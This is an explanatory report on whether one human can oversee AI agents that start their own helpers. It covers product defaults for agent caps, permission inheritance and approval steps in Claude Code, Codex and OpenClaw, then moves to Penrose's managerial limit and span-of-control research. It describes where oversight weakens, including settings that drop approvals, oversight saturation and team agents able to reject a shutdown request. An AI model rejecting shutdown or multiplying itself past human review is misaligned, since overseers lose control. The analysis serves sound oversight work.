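# Can One Human Oversee an AI Agent Workforce That Decides Its Own Headcount?

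## What does it mean for AI agents to decide their own headcount?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result, and repeats until it has finished. The leading products now also give agents a tool for starting other agents, so an agent can split up a job, hand out the pieces and combine the results. The person who set the job may end up with five or fifty agents working on it without having chosen the number.

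Companies have always added workers slowly, because somebody has to find each new employee, agree on pay, explain the work and supervise it, and the people who can do this are few and busy. An agent workforce that adds to itself can grow without taking any of their time. It may still need their time to stay under control, because a person remains answerable for what the agents do and can't read or think faster as their number grows.

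The overseer is the person answerable for the agents, and headcount is the number of agents running at one time for one overseer. A lead agent splits up work and assigns it to other agents. A helper agent, called a "subagent" in most product manuals, works on a task that another agent gave it. Spawning is when an existing agent starts a new one.

### How one agent starts another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that repeatedly turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model, and it can include checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. The scaffold adds tools, memory and other services. The report uses "plans" to mean that an agent's output would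 count as planning if a person had produced it, without making any claim about understanding or intent. An agent "decides" its headcount in the same sense. The model's output contains a request to start another agent, and the harness carries it out, without a person choosing when to start agents or how many.

In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, the lead agent starts a helper by calling a tool named Agent with a prompt that describes the task, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The harness then opens a fresh session of the model with its own context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The lead agent passes on only the prompt, so the prompt has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision that the helper needs. Even if an overseer has spent an hour explaining to the lead agent what matters and what to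 leave alone, the helper receives only what the lead agent wrote down.

The helper does start with some context, though. The harness gives it standing instructions for its role, the project's instruction file and the definitions of the tools it may use. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it usually also gets a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the lead agent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. The exception is a fork, a helper that begins with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

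Permissions pass from the main agent to its helpers more freely than information does. If the overseer sets the main session to accept file edits without asking, or to skip permission prompts, every helper runs in that mode too, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code then ignores a stricter setting in the helper's own definition. A helper can skip the prompts only if the main session does. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, it reapplies to each new helper the user's choices about approvals and about the sandbox, which limits the files and network an agent can reach. In OpenAI's programming interface for agents, helpers can also use the external tools the developer has connected, with the credentials for them, and they all share one file system. An overseer who relaxes a rule for the main agent therefore relaxes it for every helper the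 session starts afterwards, however many it starts. The owner can narrow this by listing the tools a kind of helper may use, so that a code reviewer, for example, can read files but not change them.

A helper agent sends its own requests to the model, and these count towards the same bill or usage allowance as the lead agent's unless someone sets up a separate budget. Vendors measure this usage in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

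A helper normally ends by sending a final message. Everything it read and tried stays in its own context, and the lead agent may shorten the message further before the overseer sees it. A helper can also end because of an error, because someone stops it, or because it reaches its turn limit. If it reaches the limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial. The lead agent can resume most finished helpers with their full history. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports a talk by Clement Pang, who built Intent, an open-source system for running many agents. Long-running agents in Intent "retire" before their context fills up. A new agent starts, the two exchange information, and the old one stops, so the headcount stays the same but the overseer has a different worker.

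### Who fixes the number

A person can set the number of helpers, or the lead agent can choose it, up to a limit set by a person. Agents can also propose additions for a person to approve, or spawn agents that spawn more, limited only by money or computing power. Real products mix these arrangements, and changing one setting is often enough to move a product from one to the next.

In Codex, as of mid-June 2026, the user set the number of helper agents. Codex started helpers only on explicit request. One of OpenAI's sample prompts lists six points to check in a proposed code change, from security to unreliable tests, and asks for one agent per point, six in all. An experimental batch tool started one helper per spreadsheet row, so the user could tell the total in advance, though the harness may run only a few at a time. By default, helpers could not start helpers of their own. OpenAI advised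 keeping that default because, with deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate can lead to repeated rounds of new agents.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a release later the same month that kept the old behaviour as an "explicit-request-only" mode and added a "proactive" mode. In proactive mode, Codex may start helpers without being asked, for example when a task matches the description of a helper the user has defined. The caps on number and depth still apply, so the person sets the maximum number of helpers rather than the exact number.

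Claude Code normally lets the model choose how many agents to use. Anthropic says Claude "decides on its own when to spawn a subagent and how many". The developer can cap how many layers deep the subagents nest, how many run at once, and how much the whole job may spend, but only the first two are capped by default. If 20 subagents are running and the lead agent requests another, the harness returns an error and refuses new requests until the count falls below 20. OpenAI's programming interface has the same kind of cap, set at six by default. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, Claude Code's /batch command has Claude split one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, so the model chooses the number within a set range.

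A ceiling of this sort limits headcount, the number of agents running at once, but not how many an overseer will have had by the end of the day. Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of helpers a session may start. If each lasted ten minutes, a session running 20 at a time could go through 120 in an hour. The running count can also exceed 20, because a finished helper that resumes takes up a place without any check.

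Approval by a person looks like the firmest of these arrangements, and the closest documented case is dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature for large jobs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude writes a short program that starts the agents, passes results between them and controls what runs next. A single run can use dozens to hundreds of agents. Before it starts, Claude Code shows the person the planned phases, and the person can run them, cancel, or view the program.

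The person overseeing the agents seldom approves a specific number of them. For example, Anthropic publishes a sample program that audits a website's code for missing security checks. Its first agent lists every file in a folder, and the program then starts one agent for each file. The headcount depends on that list, so the person who approves the program agrees to a staffing rule without knowing how many agents it will start. The headcount also has two fixed limits, which Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a third-party guide, puts at 16 agents at once and 1,000 in a run. The user can choose a size guideline as well, but Anthropic sends it to the model as advice, and a prompt that calls for a larger run overrides it.

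Some settings also reduce or remove the approval step. In manual mode, the prompt appears at every run unless the user has waived it for a particular saved workflow. In auto mode, where a second model screens the agents' actions in place of the user, it appears only at the first launch. It never appears when a session bypasses permissions, or when another program runs the session unattended and the general permission rules decide instead. Workflows can handle very large jobs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the programmer Jarred Sumner used them to translate Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines in eleven days.

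No product described here ships with money as the only limit, but two come near it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows each agent five active helpers by default, and it applies this limit to every agent separately, at whatever depth. A nested lead agent does not share its superior's places; it gets its own. With *d* layers of helpers the most that can be active is

5 + 5² + … + 5ᵈ,

which comes to 5 for one layer, 30 for two, 155 for three and 780 for four. The only thing that holds the sum down is the separate cap on depth, and an owner who raises that cap has left the rest to the bill and the hardware. Claude Code's ceiling of 20 counts the helpers of the whole session together, so an extra layer there rearranges the same 20 places. The two defaults look alike in a settings file and behave quite differently as the tree grows.

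Claude Code also has a setting, called ultracode, that loosens its limits on agent numbers. It makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task without being asked. While it is on, Anthropic stops enforcing the limit of 20 on ordinary helpers and drops the launch approval in auto mode, reasoning that the user has already opted in to large runs. The depth limit and the fixed limits on each workflow still apply, but one request can start several workflows in a row. In practice, such a session is likely to reach the user's allowance first. If that happens during a workflow on a subscription plan, Anthropic can pause the run until the allowance resets and then let it continue without anyone restarting it.

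The defaults, with the dates on which they held, were as follows.

| System | Agents at once | Layers of helpers | Other defaults | Date |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | 6 open threads | 1 | 30 minutes per helper in spreadsheet batches | 17 June 2026 |
| Claude Code, dynamic workflow | 16 per run | – | 1,000 agents per run | 21 July 2026 |
| OpenClaw | 5 active helpers for each agent | set by a depth cap | nested lead agents get their own places | 9 September 2026 |
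| OpenAI's programming interface | 6, not counting the lead agent | – | delegation is off until the developer enables it | 27 October 2026 |
| Claude Code, ordinary helpers | 20 per session | 3 | no limit on total helpers or on spending | 23 November 2026 |

Claude Code's limits on agents starting other agents have changed quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced agent teams, in which a lead agent directs several full Claude Code sessions that can also message each other. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, explained that team members could not start their own teams, a deliberate limit to prevent endless recursion, runaway costs and the loss of human oversight. Teams are still experimental and off by default, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Ordinary helpers also could not start helpers until 9 June 2026, when a new version let them do so up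 to five layers deep (Claude Fast, *Claude Code Nested Subagents*). By November the default limit was three layers.

Some vendors publish results without saying how many agents produced them. Google (2026) describes Teamwork, a feature of its Antigravity coding platform, as a way for autonomous teams of agents to work for hours or days. It credits Teamwork with solving seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. The announcement does not include the size of the teams or who sets it.

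Spawning happens on the owner's systems, under the owner's accounts and at the owner's expense. An AI that copies itself to machines outside the owner's control is a separate security and containment problem, because the owner's spending caps and stop buttons do not work there.

### What a new agent costs

A lead agent adds a helper with one tool call, and the helper starts work within seconds. A company hiring an employee typically spends weeks finding and interviewing candidates, commits to a wage, and then waits while the new person learns the job. The helper needs no contract and uses tokens only while it runs, though Anthropic warns that running several agents at once multiplies token use. Even a helper that wasn't worth starting stops once it reports back.

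A helper agent's induction consists of whatever the lead agent puts in its prompt, whereas a new employee learns the purpose of a project over weeks of meetings and corrections. Osmani finds that the quality of this briefing matters a good deal. He says that "Build me an app" wastes tokens while the agents flail, but five clearly defined tasks with a specification produce something good. When the model chooses the headcount, the lead agent decides that another helper is needed, defines its task and briefs it, all in one message that the overseer may never open.

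Of all the work involved in adding a worker, learning how far to trust it has shrunk least. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) compares a new agent to a new colleague, because people need several rounds of feedback to learn what either can do and how to describe a task to them. The company's own teams check an agent's work by hand at first and give it more freedom one type of task at a time. Some of its engineers have let agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, but they started with less. Once a team has written down a role that works, anyone in the company can start more agents of that type, and what people learned about the first largely applies to the rest. However, the tests need repeating whenever the underlying model changes, which currently happens often. A lead agent in Claude Code can also start a general-purpose helper whose role no person has defined,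 so there may be no record of similar work to judge it by.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

Overseeing agents means seeing what they do, judging it, and being able to stop or correct it in time. An overseer can have any of these without the others, and the products provide them through separate features.

To oversee an agent, a person first has to know it exists. Claude Code lists running helpers as a tree and shows next to each one how many helpers are below it. In a workflow, the overseer can open any agent and read its prompt, recent actions and result. When a helper succeeds, its row disappears immediately. The overseer can still open its transcript from the screen for 30 seconds, but after that has to go to the stored files. OpenAI's interface announces each new helper in a stream of events, so an overseer who watches the stream knows how many agents there are. The stream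 shows less about what they are doing, because entries about coordination can leave out what the agents wrote to each other. The full record of a helper's work is in its saved history.

Judging an agent's work means comparing what it did, or is about to do, with what the overseer wanted. This takes human attention, which software can ration but not increase. When a helper in Claude Code needs permission for an action, the request appears in the main session with the helper's name on it. If the overseer grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant applies to every agent in that session, not only the one that asked. David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, where an in-house agent is the top contributor of code, said at the event Wroblewski covered that human attention is now the limiting factor. Some teams at Anthropic cap how much work their agents do in a day,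 partly to keep the amount of human review manageable. Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more than people can meaningfully examine. Reid and colleagues include oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the system-level failures of multi-agent deployments.

Agents sometimes escalate a decision, which means passing it up to their supervisor. Claude Code doesn't give ordinary helper agents the tool for asking the human overseer a question. A helper can trigger a permission request that reaches the overseer, but if it is only unsure what the overseer would want, it has to say so in its report and leave the lead agent to raise it.

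An overseer's interventions range from refusing a single action to shutting down the whole group. Claude Code lets the overseer deny one request and leave the helper running, stop one agent, or pause an entire workflow. When Codex runs unattended, a helper's action fails if it needs fresh approval, and the lead agent gets the error. Stopping agents that are already working can take longer. In Claude Code's agent teams, as Osmani described them in February, a team member finishes its current request or tool call before it shuts down, and it can reject the lead agent's shutdown request with an explanation. A stopped workflow stays on the screen while any of its processes are still running, and a second stop command signals them again.

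When a workforce sets its own size, its overseer also needs to see, judge and correct the headcount, and a safeguard may help with only some of these. Claude Code shows a warning that points to the stop control once a workflow has scheduled more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The warning does not slow the run, so it helps only an overseer who is looking at the screen and can tell whether the job justifies so many agents. The ceiling of 20 running agents holds whether or not anyone is watching, but the refusal goes to the lead agent and doesn't show whether the 20 already running were worth starting.

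## Why did managers' limited time cap the growth of firms?

The limit of 20 running agents in Claude Code is a setting that Anthropic can change in the next release. Firms that employ people have seldom needed such a setting, because their managers run out of time to take on new staff. The economist Edith Penrose explained how this happens in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Economists now call it the Penrose effect when a shortage of experienced managers limits how fast a firm can grow.

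Pattit, Pattit and Spender (2024) relate in *Edith T. Penrose* that Penrose joined a research project on business growth at Johns Hopkins University partly because she needed the money. She had previously worked on wartime food policy and written a dissertation on the international patent system. After nine months of reading for the project, she concluded that the existing theory was of little help. Textbooks of the time described a firm that reacted to market prices and had no internal workings, but Penrose wanted "a definition of a firm with 'insides'". She defined a firm as an administrative organisation and a collection of productive resources. She asked how a firm gets from one size to the next, whereas earlier economists had mostly asked what size of firm was cheapest to run.

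### Penrose's argument

For a firm to grow, somebody has to decide what it will do next and with which people, and then see it through. Penrose thought the firm's own experienced managers had to do this. They need not control every detail, but they must "at least know and approve" the firm's plans and operations (Penrose, quoted in Tan and Mahoney, 2007, *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*).

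These managers know each other and how things are done at the firm, and the firm can't buy that knowledge. Mahoney's *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)* summarises the point that an administrative group is more than a collection of individuals because its members have experience of working together. A gifted manager hired from a competitor will arrive without years of experience with these colleagues. The firm can't put the knowledge in a manual either, because, as Tan and Mahoney explain, decisions inside a firm are too complex to reduce to a blueprint that recruits could follow.

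New managers learn by working alongside existing ones, so they take up the existing managers' time before they add any of their own. The firm needs its existing managers "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct" new staff, in Mahoney's paraphrase. Newcomers also need real projects to practise on, which the existing managers have to plan first. So the same few people have to run the current expansion and train the people who would run the next one. When the expansion is fast, they tend to neglect the training, which leaves the firm with too few managers for its next step.

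A firm can hire as many people as it can pay, but Penrose argued that it will work less efficiently if it expands faster than its people can gain experience working together. Her limit applies to the number of people a firm can absorb, which may be well below the number it can recruit.

The limit applies to the firm's rate of growth, not its final size. After a year or two, the recruits know the firm and can also plan and teach. The firm develops routines for recurring problems, which then need less attention, and managers become available when their projects end. Penrose called this the receding managerial limit. The available managers also give the firm a reason to expand again, because much of their knowledge is worth more inside this firm than anywhere else and is wasted if they are idle.

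### A simple model

A small model makes the argument easier to follow. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it does not come from Penrose. Suppose a firm's managers have *m* hours a week between them. Each existing worker takes *a* hours a week to run, and each recruit takes *b* hours to absorb. With *N* workers, the managers have *m* − *aN* hours left over, so the number of people they can add in a week is at most

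(*m* − *aN*) / *b*.

Suppose managers have 40 hours a week (*m*), each current employee takes up 1 of those hours (*a*), and adding a new person takes 4 (*b*). A firm of 10 people has 30 management hours to spare and can add 7.5 people a week, while a firm of 40 has none to spare and can't add anyone.

If the firm of 10 hires as many people as it can absorb, and each recruit becomes an ordinary worker after a week, it adds 7.5 people in the first week, then 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2 in the next three. Growth slows because each person already added takes an hour a week that would otherwise go to new recruits. If the firm instead hired 15 people in the first week, the managers would need 60 hours for the recruits and 10 for the existing workers, but they have only 40. Some recruits would start work half trained, or some existing workers would go unsupervised.

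The two demands on managers' time affect growth differently. Halving the time it takes to absorb a recruit, from four hours to two, lets the firm of 10 add 15 people a week, but it still stops growing at 40. Halving the time it takes to run a worker raises that limit to 80. The limit is *m*/*a*, the most workers the managers have time to run. For a single manager, this is the span of control, which the next section covers.

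So far the model has a maximum size, and Penrose said there was none. The difference is that the model holds *m* fixed, while in Penrose's account it grows. Suppose that one of the 40 workers has learned enough to become a manager. The firm now has two managers with 80 hours between them and 39 workers, so it can add about ten people a week. More generally, if a firm has *M* managers with *m* hours each, its weekly growth rate is at most

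(*mM*/*N* − *a*) / *b*.

With one manager for every 20 workers, the firm can grow by 25% a week, whether it has 20 workers or 20,000. It can sustain that rate as long as its number of managers grows just as fast. The model leaves out the time it takes to turn a worker into a manager, which Penrose thought a firm could not shorten.

### Testing for the Penrose effect

Economists can't observe the spare hours of managers in thousands of firms, so they test whether firms that grow unusually fast in one period grow more slowly in the next. They would expect this pattern if managers' time limits growth, because managers would still be integrating the people they had already hired.

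Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, applied this test to Japanese multinationals that had entered industries in the United States. Rapid expansion in one period reduced growth in the next for firms in highly globalised industries, highly unionised industries, and industries with a lot of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Managers in these industries may be especially busy because they have to coordinate across borders, negotiate with unions or teach by example.

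In their 2007 paper, Tan and Mahoney followed 118 investments by 92 Japanese firms that had entered US manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1990. On average, the workforce grew by 186% between the first and fourth years and by 47% between the fourth and seventh. This slowdown is weak evidence that managers' time limited growth, since new operations start small and nearly always slow down. The test is whether the operations that grew fastest in the first period slowed down most in the second.

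Across all the operations, fast early growth went with slightly faster later growth. The slowdown Penrose predicted appeared only in unpredictable markets and in operations to which the parent company had sent few of its experienced managers from Japan, and it was small. In the fitted equation, an extra 100 percentage points of early growth went with about 3 points less later growth in an operation with no Japanese expatriates, and about 10 points more where expatriates made up a fifth of the staff.

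Those conditions fit the theory. Expatriates know the firm and can teach others about it, and managers in an unpredictable market have to spend time working out what is going on. Parent companies with a longer history in Japan also sustained their growth better, which Tan and Mahoney attribute to established routines that save managers' time. But a company may well send more expatriates to operations it already plans to keep expanding, in which case the planned growth would explain the expatriates rather than result from them.

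Who the managers are may matter too. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (Chen, Kang and Butler, 2018) studied listed manufacturers in Taiwan and found the Penrose effect more likely where members of the top team had similar education, professional backgrounds and lengths of service on the team. A change in the proportion of executives responsible for a particular function could weaken the effect. These results suggest that the simple model is wrong to treat every management hour as the same, since a team made up entirely of engineers, for example, may have nobody who can set up a sales office.

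*The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited* (Gander, 2010) tested a different consequence by asking whether managerial resources grow in step with firm size or faster. They grew somewhat faster in the US Department of Labor's occupation statistics for 2003 to 2006, and Gander reads this as strong support for Penrose. This evidence is less direct than the two-period test. In the model above, a firm that grows at a steady rate needs a constant ratio of managers to workers. A rising ratio suggests that each worker takes more managing as the firm gets bigger, so growth takes more and more management time. It doesn't show that firms would have grown faster with more managers.

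The largest and newest test is *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026), which used records of 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 to repeat an earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms. It separated organic growth, in which a firm hires people itself, from growth by buying other firms. Other things equal, a Dutch firm that grew 10 percentage points faster in one year grew about 4.4 points more slowly in the next, compared with about 1 point in the Swedish study. The slowdown was sharper for small firms than for large ones, and for young firms than for old ones, as one would expect if small and young firms have few experienced managers to spare. After four years the effect was about a ninth as strong as after one, which is consistent with the limit easing as newcomers learn.

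The size of the sample doesn't show what caused the pattern, though. The Dutch study compares each firm with its own record over about four years. A firm that hires 30 people for one big order and doesn't replace them when they leave would show much the same pattern, even if its managers had time to spare.

If Penrose is right that firms are held back by a shortage of managers who are used to working together, they should be able to get round the limit by buying another firm with its management team. In the Swedish study, firms hired faster immediately after making acquisitions. In the Dutch study, acquisitions slightly reduced a firm's own hiring in the following year and increased it only after two to four years. The managers who come with an acquisition know each other but not their new colleagues, and somebody at the buying firm has to align the two firms' accounts, procedures and personnel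 policies. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that the Dutch buyers, which were smaller and younger on average and often hiring quickly at the same time, had fewer people to do this.

Professional partnerships are another good test of this limit, because only partners manage and becoming one takes years. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Penrose effect in the internationalization of professional service firms*, studied 48 large Japanese patent firms from 2002 to 2010. As the foreign share of a firm's clients rose, its foreign business grew more slowly. This effect weakened at higher shares, presumably because the partners had by then learned the work and built a department to handle it. Part of the slowdown may be arithmetic, since growth rates usually fall as the business they are measured against gets bigger.

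In 2007 Tan and Mahoney described the earlier tests of the Penrose effect as "supportive, but not robust", which is still a fair description. Studies have found the two-period slowdown in several countries and at different times, but its strength varies widely, and most of the tests can't distinguish managers' limited time from other causes. The evidence is most convincing where the effect varies with the supply of experienced people, as it does with the expatriates and the young Dutch firms.

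### When owners don't trust managers

In Penrose's account, managers gladly hand over work once a newcomer has learned it. Some owners still refuse because they fear being cheated.

Much of the evidence comes from Indian textile firms. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave randomly chosen plants free consulting on management practices and compared them with plants that got none. The experiment covered 17 firms between 2008 and 2011, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. Productivity in the plants that adopted the practices rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants.

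Bloom and colleagues conclude that limited managerial time kept well-run firms from expanding and driving the others out of business, even though better management pays so well. Bloom (2011), in a policy brief also called *Does Management Matter?*, traces these limits to trust. Many of India's best-managed firms can't grow, Bloom writes, because their owners won't let anyone outside the family make decisions. Owners are wary of giving outsiders much power because the courts are so overloaded that prosecuting a manager for fraud is extremely hard. These firms already had about 300 employees each, as Bloom notes elsewhere.

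This kind of distrust turns Penrose's limit on the rate of growth into a limit on size. In her account, *m* grows because newcomers gain experience and become managers. In a firm that only relatives may run, *m* stops growing when the owner has no more relatives to appoint, however many capable people work there. The firm then stays near the largest size the family has time to manage.

The random assignment supports the finding about productivity but not the explanation about families and courts, because the experiment didn't randomize family ties or courts. One result of the experiment is still relevant to that explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues reported that firms with better management practices also delegated more decisions, which they linked to better information. An owner with reliable figures on output and stock can notice theft without being on the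 factory floor, and so has less to fear from a manager outside the family. Delegation seems to depend on the owner's information as well as the owner's ability to act on it.

*Lack of Selection and Imperfect Managerial Contracts* (Akcigit, Alp and Peters, 2014) models how limited delegation affects a whole economy. In the model, a firm can't write an enforceable contract about how hard a manager works, so it limits how much it delegates. Innovative firms then don't expand enough to force weak ones out of the market. Akcigit and colleagues offer this as a reason why many firms in poor countries neither grow nor close.

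### Were money or customers the real limit?

Managers' limited time can hold a firm back, but so can being unable to borrow or having already sold as much as its customers want.

The evidence on finance favours Penrose but isn't decisive. Tan and Mahoney's 2007 study controlled for each parent company's working capital relative to its sales and found no clear connection with later growth in America. But all the parents were listed on the Japanese stock exchange, and such companies are among the least likely to run short of money. The Dutch and Swedish studies offer a rougher comparison. Interest rates averaged 9.93% in Sweden and 0.46% in the Netherlands over the years studied. If expensive credit were the main reason fast growth doesn't last, the slowdown should have been weaker in the Netherlands, but it was several times stronger. However, the Dutch firms were also much smaller, averaging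 about 13 employees against 42, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit.

Franchising shows how hard it is to tell whether managers' time or money limits a firm's growth. Tan and Mahoney cite two American studies from the 1990s in which firms that franchised their outlets grew faster than firms that opened and ran their own. They take this as evidence for Penrose, because a franchisee manages the outlet and the parent company has less to supervise. But the franchisee usually pays for the outlet too, so the parent may have grown faster because it needed less money. The Indian experiment has the same difficulty. The owners opened new plants after their management improved, but the improvement also made them more productive, which may have given them more money to build with.

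Limited demand is the more serious rival explanation, because it predicts the same slowdown. A firm that has just grown fast may have already won the easiest customers, leaving those who are harder to win. The original Swedish study included this in its explanation, alongside the strain on managers. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues tried to account for it by adding measures of the opportunities in each firm's industry and region, such as the share of new firms and of firms bringing new products to market. The slowdown stayed the same, so a general shortage of opportunities in the industry is an unlikely cause. But these measures can't show whether a particular firm had run out of new customers to win.

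Demand may even explain why firms have so few managers. In a theoretical model by Ferraro and Iacopetta (2022), an owner who hires managers has to offer them incentive pay, which is worthwhile only once the market is large enough. Until then, owners run their firms themselves. A lack of customers explains both why these firms are small and why they have no managers, though an economist might blame their size on the lack of managers. This applies best to firms that have never had a professional manager. It explains less about the Indian textile firms, whose owners opened more plants soon after the consultants' visit, when the market had presumably changed little.

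Each of the three limits can hold a firm back at different times. A firm without orders has managers with spare time, so adding more managers would not make it grow. Penrose's limit starts to matter when the firm has the money and customers to expand but its experienced managers have no time left.

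## How many subordinates can one manager supervise?

The manager in the simple model above had time to supervise 40 workers. Real managers supervise from a couple of people to ninety, and writers on management have argued for a century about what the limit is. A manager's span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to them.

### Graicunas's formula

Armies gave each commander few direct subordinates long before anyone had a theory of why. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that an average brain can handle three to six other brains. He wanted groups nearer three at the top of an organisation and nearer six at the bottom. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, quoted Hamilton and tried to give the rule a theoretical basis. Graicunas's *Relationship in Organization*, best known from a 1937 reprint, argues that supervisors underestimate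 their load because they count only their own dealings with each subordinate.

Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom has a relationship with each of them, which makes two. Each behaves differently when the other is present, which makes two more. Tom also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick when they work together without him, which brings the total to six relationships.

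With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships, since each subordinate has a view of every other. For the group relationships, Graicunas takes each subordinate in turn and counts every set of colleagues who might also be present. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such sets for each person. Adding everything up gives

*n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
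| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 |

Adding a fifth subordinate increases a supervisor's working capacity by 25% (Graicunas wrote 20%) but increases complexity by 127%. Graicunas concluded that, unless the work is routine, a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and in most cases only four.

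However, the formula doesn't set a limit by itself. Graicunas got one by assuming that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, exactly the numbers for a team of four. The paper's only psychological evidence is that most people can't hold more than about six digits in mind at once, which is no reason to set the limit at 28 group relationships rather than 75.

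The total also treats every possible relationship as equally demanding. Nearly all of the 5,210 relationships for a team of ten involve one subordinate and a group of colleagues, and most of those groups will never meet with the supervisor. Graicunas had no way to weight the relationships and chose the most inclusive count as the safest. His alternative, which counts each pair and each group only once, gives 21 for a team of four, 41 for five and 1,068 for ten.

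Advocates of narrow spans liked the paper because it gave a theoretical reason for a limit they knew only from experience. One of them was Lyndall Urwick, who had helped Graicunas write it and co-edited the 1937 reprint. According to *Span of Control* (Nickols, 2012), Urwick was still defending the limit in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1956. By then many firms wanted flatter structures so that they could employ fewer managers and let people lower down make more decisions. Urwick replied that the harm often outweighed the savings, because subordinates of an overstretched superior wait for decisions and start to think that nobody in authority knows what they want.

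In *The Proverbs of Administration*, the political scientist Herbert Simon (1946) criticized the accepted principles of management as being like proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. The rule that each superior should have few subordinates conflicts with an equally plausible rule that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible. Simon illustrated this with two proposals for a small health department. In one, the health officer is overloaded with eleven direct reports, so the department should appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the other, those two posts already exist and cause delay and needless review, so the department should abolish them. Neither principle helps anyone choose between the proposals.

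Simon also noted that advocates of narrow spans had proposed limits of three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they arrived at the number. His argument shows that the right span depends on how much control a manager loses by supervising more people and how much delay an extra level of management adds, neither of which anyone had measured. It doesn't show that a manager can supervise any number of people. According to Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, Simon's criticism was so damaging that research on the question almost stopped.

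### Work that allows a wider span

Graicunas's exception for routine work has held up better than his limit. If subordinates do separate tasks and have little contact, the cross and group relationships hardly matter. The load then grows in proportion to the number of people, so a team of ten is two and a half times as hard to run as a team of four, rather than 118 times. Graicunas found that independent units allow a wider span even near the top. The general in command of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

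Urwick came to accept a large exception too. In *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974), he wrote that the principle doesn't apply at the lowest level of a business, where groups of workers repeat one operation and supervisors control the work through each person's output figures. A supervisor can then concentrate on the workers whose figures look wrong. This saves time only if the figures measure what the firm cares about, since a worker can sew the required number of shirts badly. Urwick added that senior workers often lead these groups without any official rank, so the official supervisor doesn't do all the supervising.

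Luther Gulick, Urwick's co-editor, thought the span depended mainly on how varied the work is, how stable the organisation is and how far apart its people are. When everyone on a team does the same job, the supervisor has only one job to understand. In a stable organisation, the supervisor also has few newcomers to train, which leaves more time for the rest of the team.

The number of subordinates per manager varies widely, as Gulick would have expected. According to Meier and Bohte, the sociologist Joan Woodward studied more than 200 British industrial firms and found that chief executives had a median of six subordinates, while first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 and some had 90. Meier and Bohte's own data on 678 Texas school districts show 13.8 teachers per administrator but only 2.4 school-level administrators per central-office administrator. Teachers do much the same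 job in separate classrooms, which probably explains part of the gap. But the number of teachers per administrator also ranged from 3 to about 30 across districts, even though they all do the same kind of work, so the nature of the work leaves a lot of room for choice.

### Wider spans since the 1980s

Chief executives' work is neither routine nor easy to divide into independent parts, so Graicunas's limit should apply most to them. Rajan and Wulf (2003), in *The Flattening Firm*, used a confidential pay survey of more than 300 large American firms to count the managers who reported directly to the chief executive. The average rose from 4.4 in 1986 to 8.2 in 1998. By Graicunas's formula, going from four subordinates to eight raises the number of relationships from 44 to 1,080. Yet these established, profitable companies kept adding direct reports for over a decade, so most of the relationships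 in the formula can't have taken much of their chief executives' time.

The chief executives had also changed how they supervised. Many firms dropped the post of chief operating officer, who typically stood between the chief executive and everyone else, and about three times as many division heads came to report directly to the chief executive. Division heads gained authority, and those who moved closer to the chief executive received higher pay and larger long-term incentives. Rajan and Wulf infer that incentive pay guided their decisions more than close monitoring did. A span of eight under this arrangement involves less supervision per person than a span of four did before, so the two spans aren't quite comparable.

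A later study, Guadalupe, Li and Wulf's *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, also found that the number of direct reports had doubled, but attributed most of the growth to functional managers, who run one activity, such as finance, for the whole company. These managers' work spans every division, so they are the kind of subordinate Graicunas thought hardest to add.

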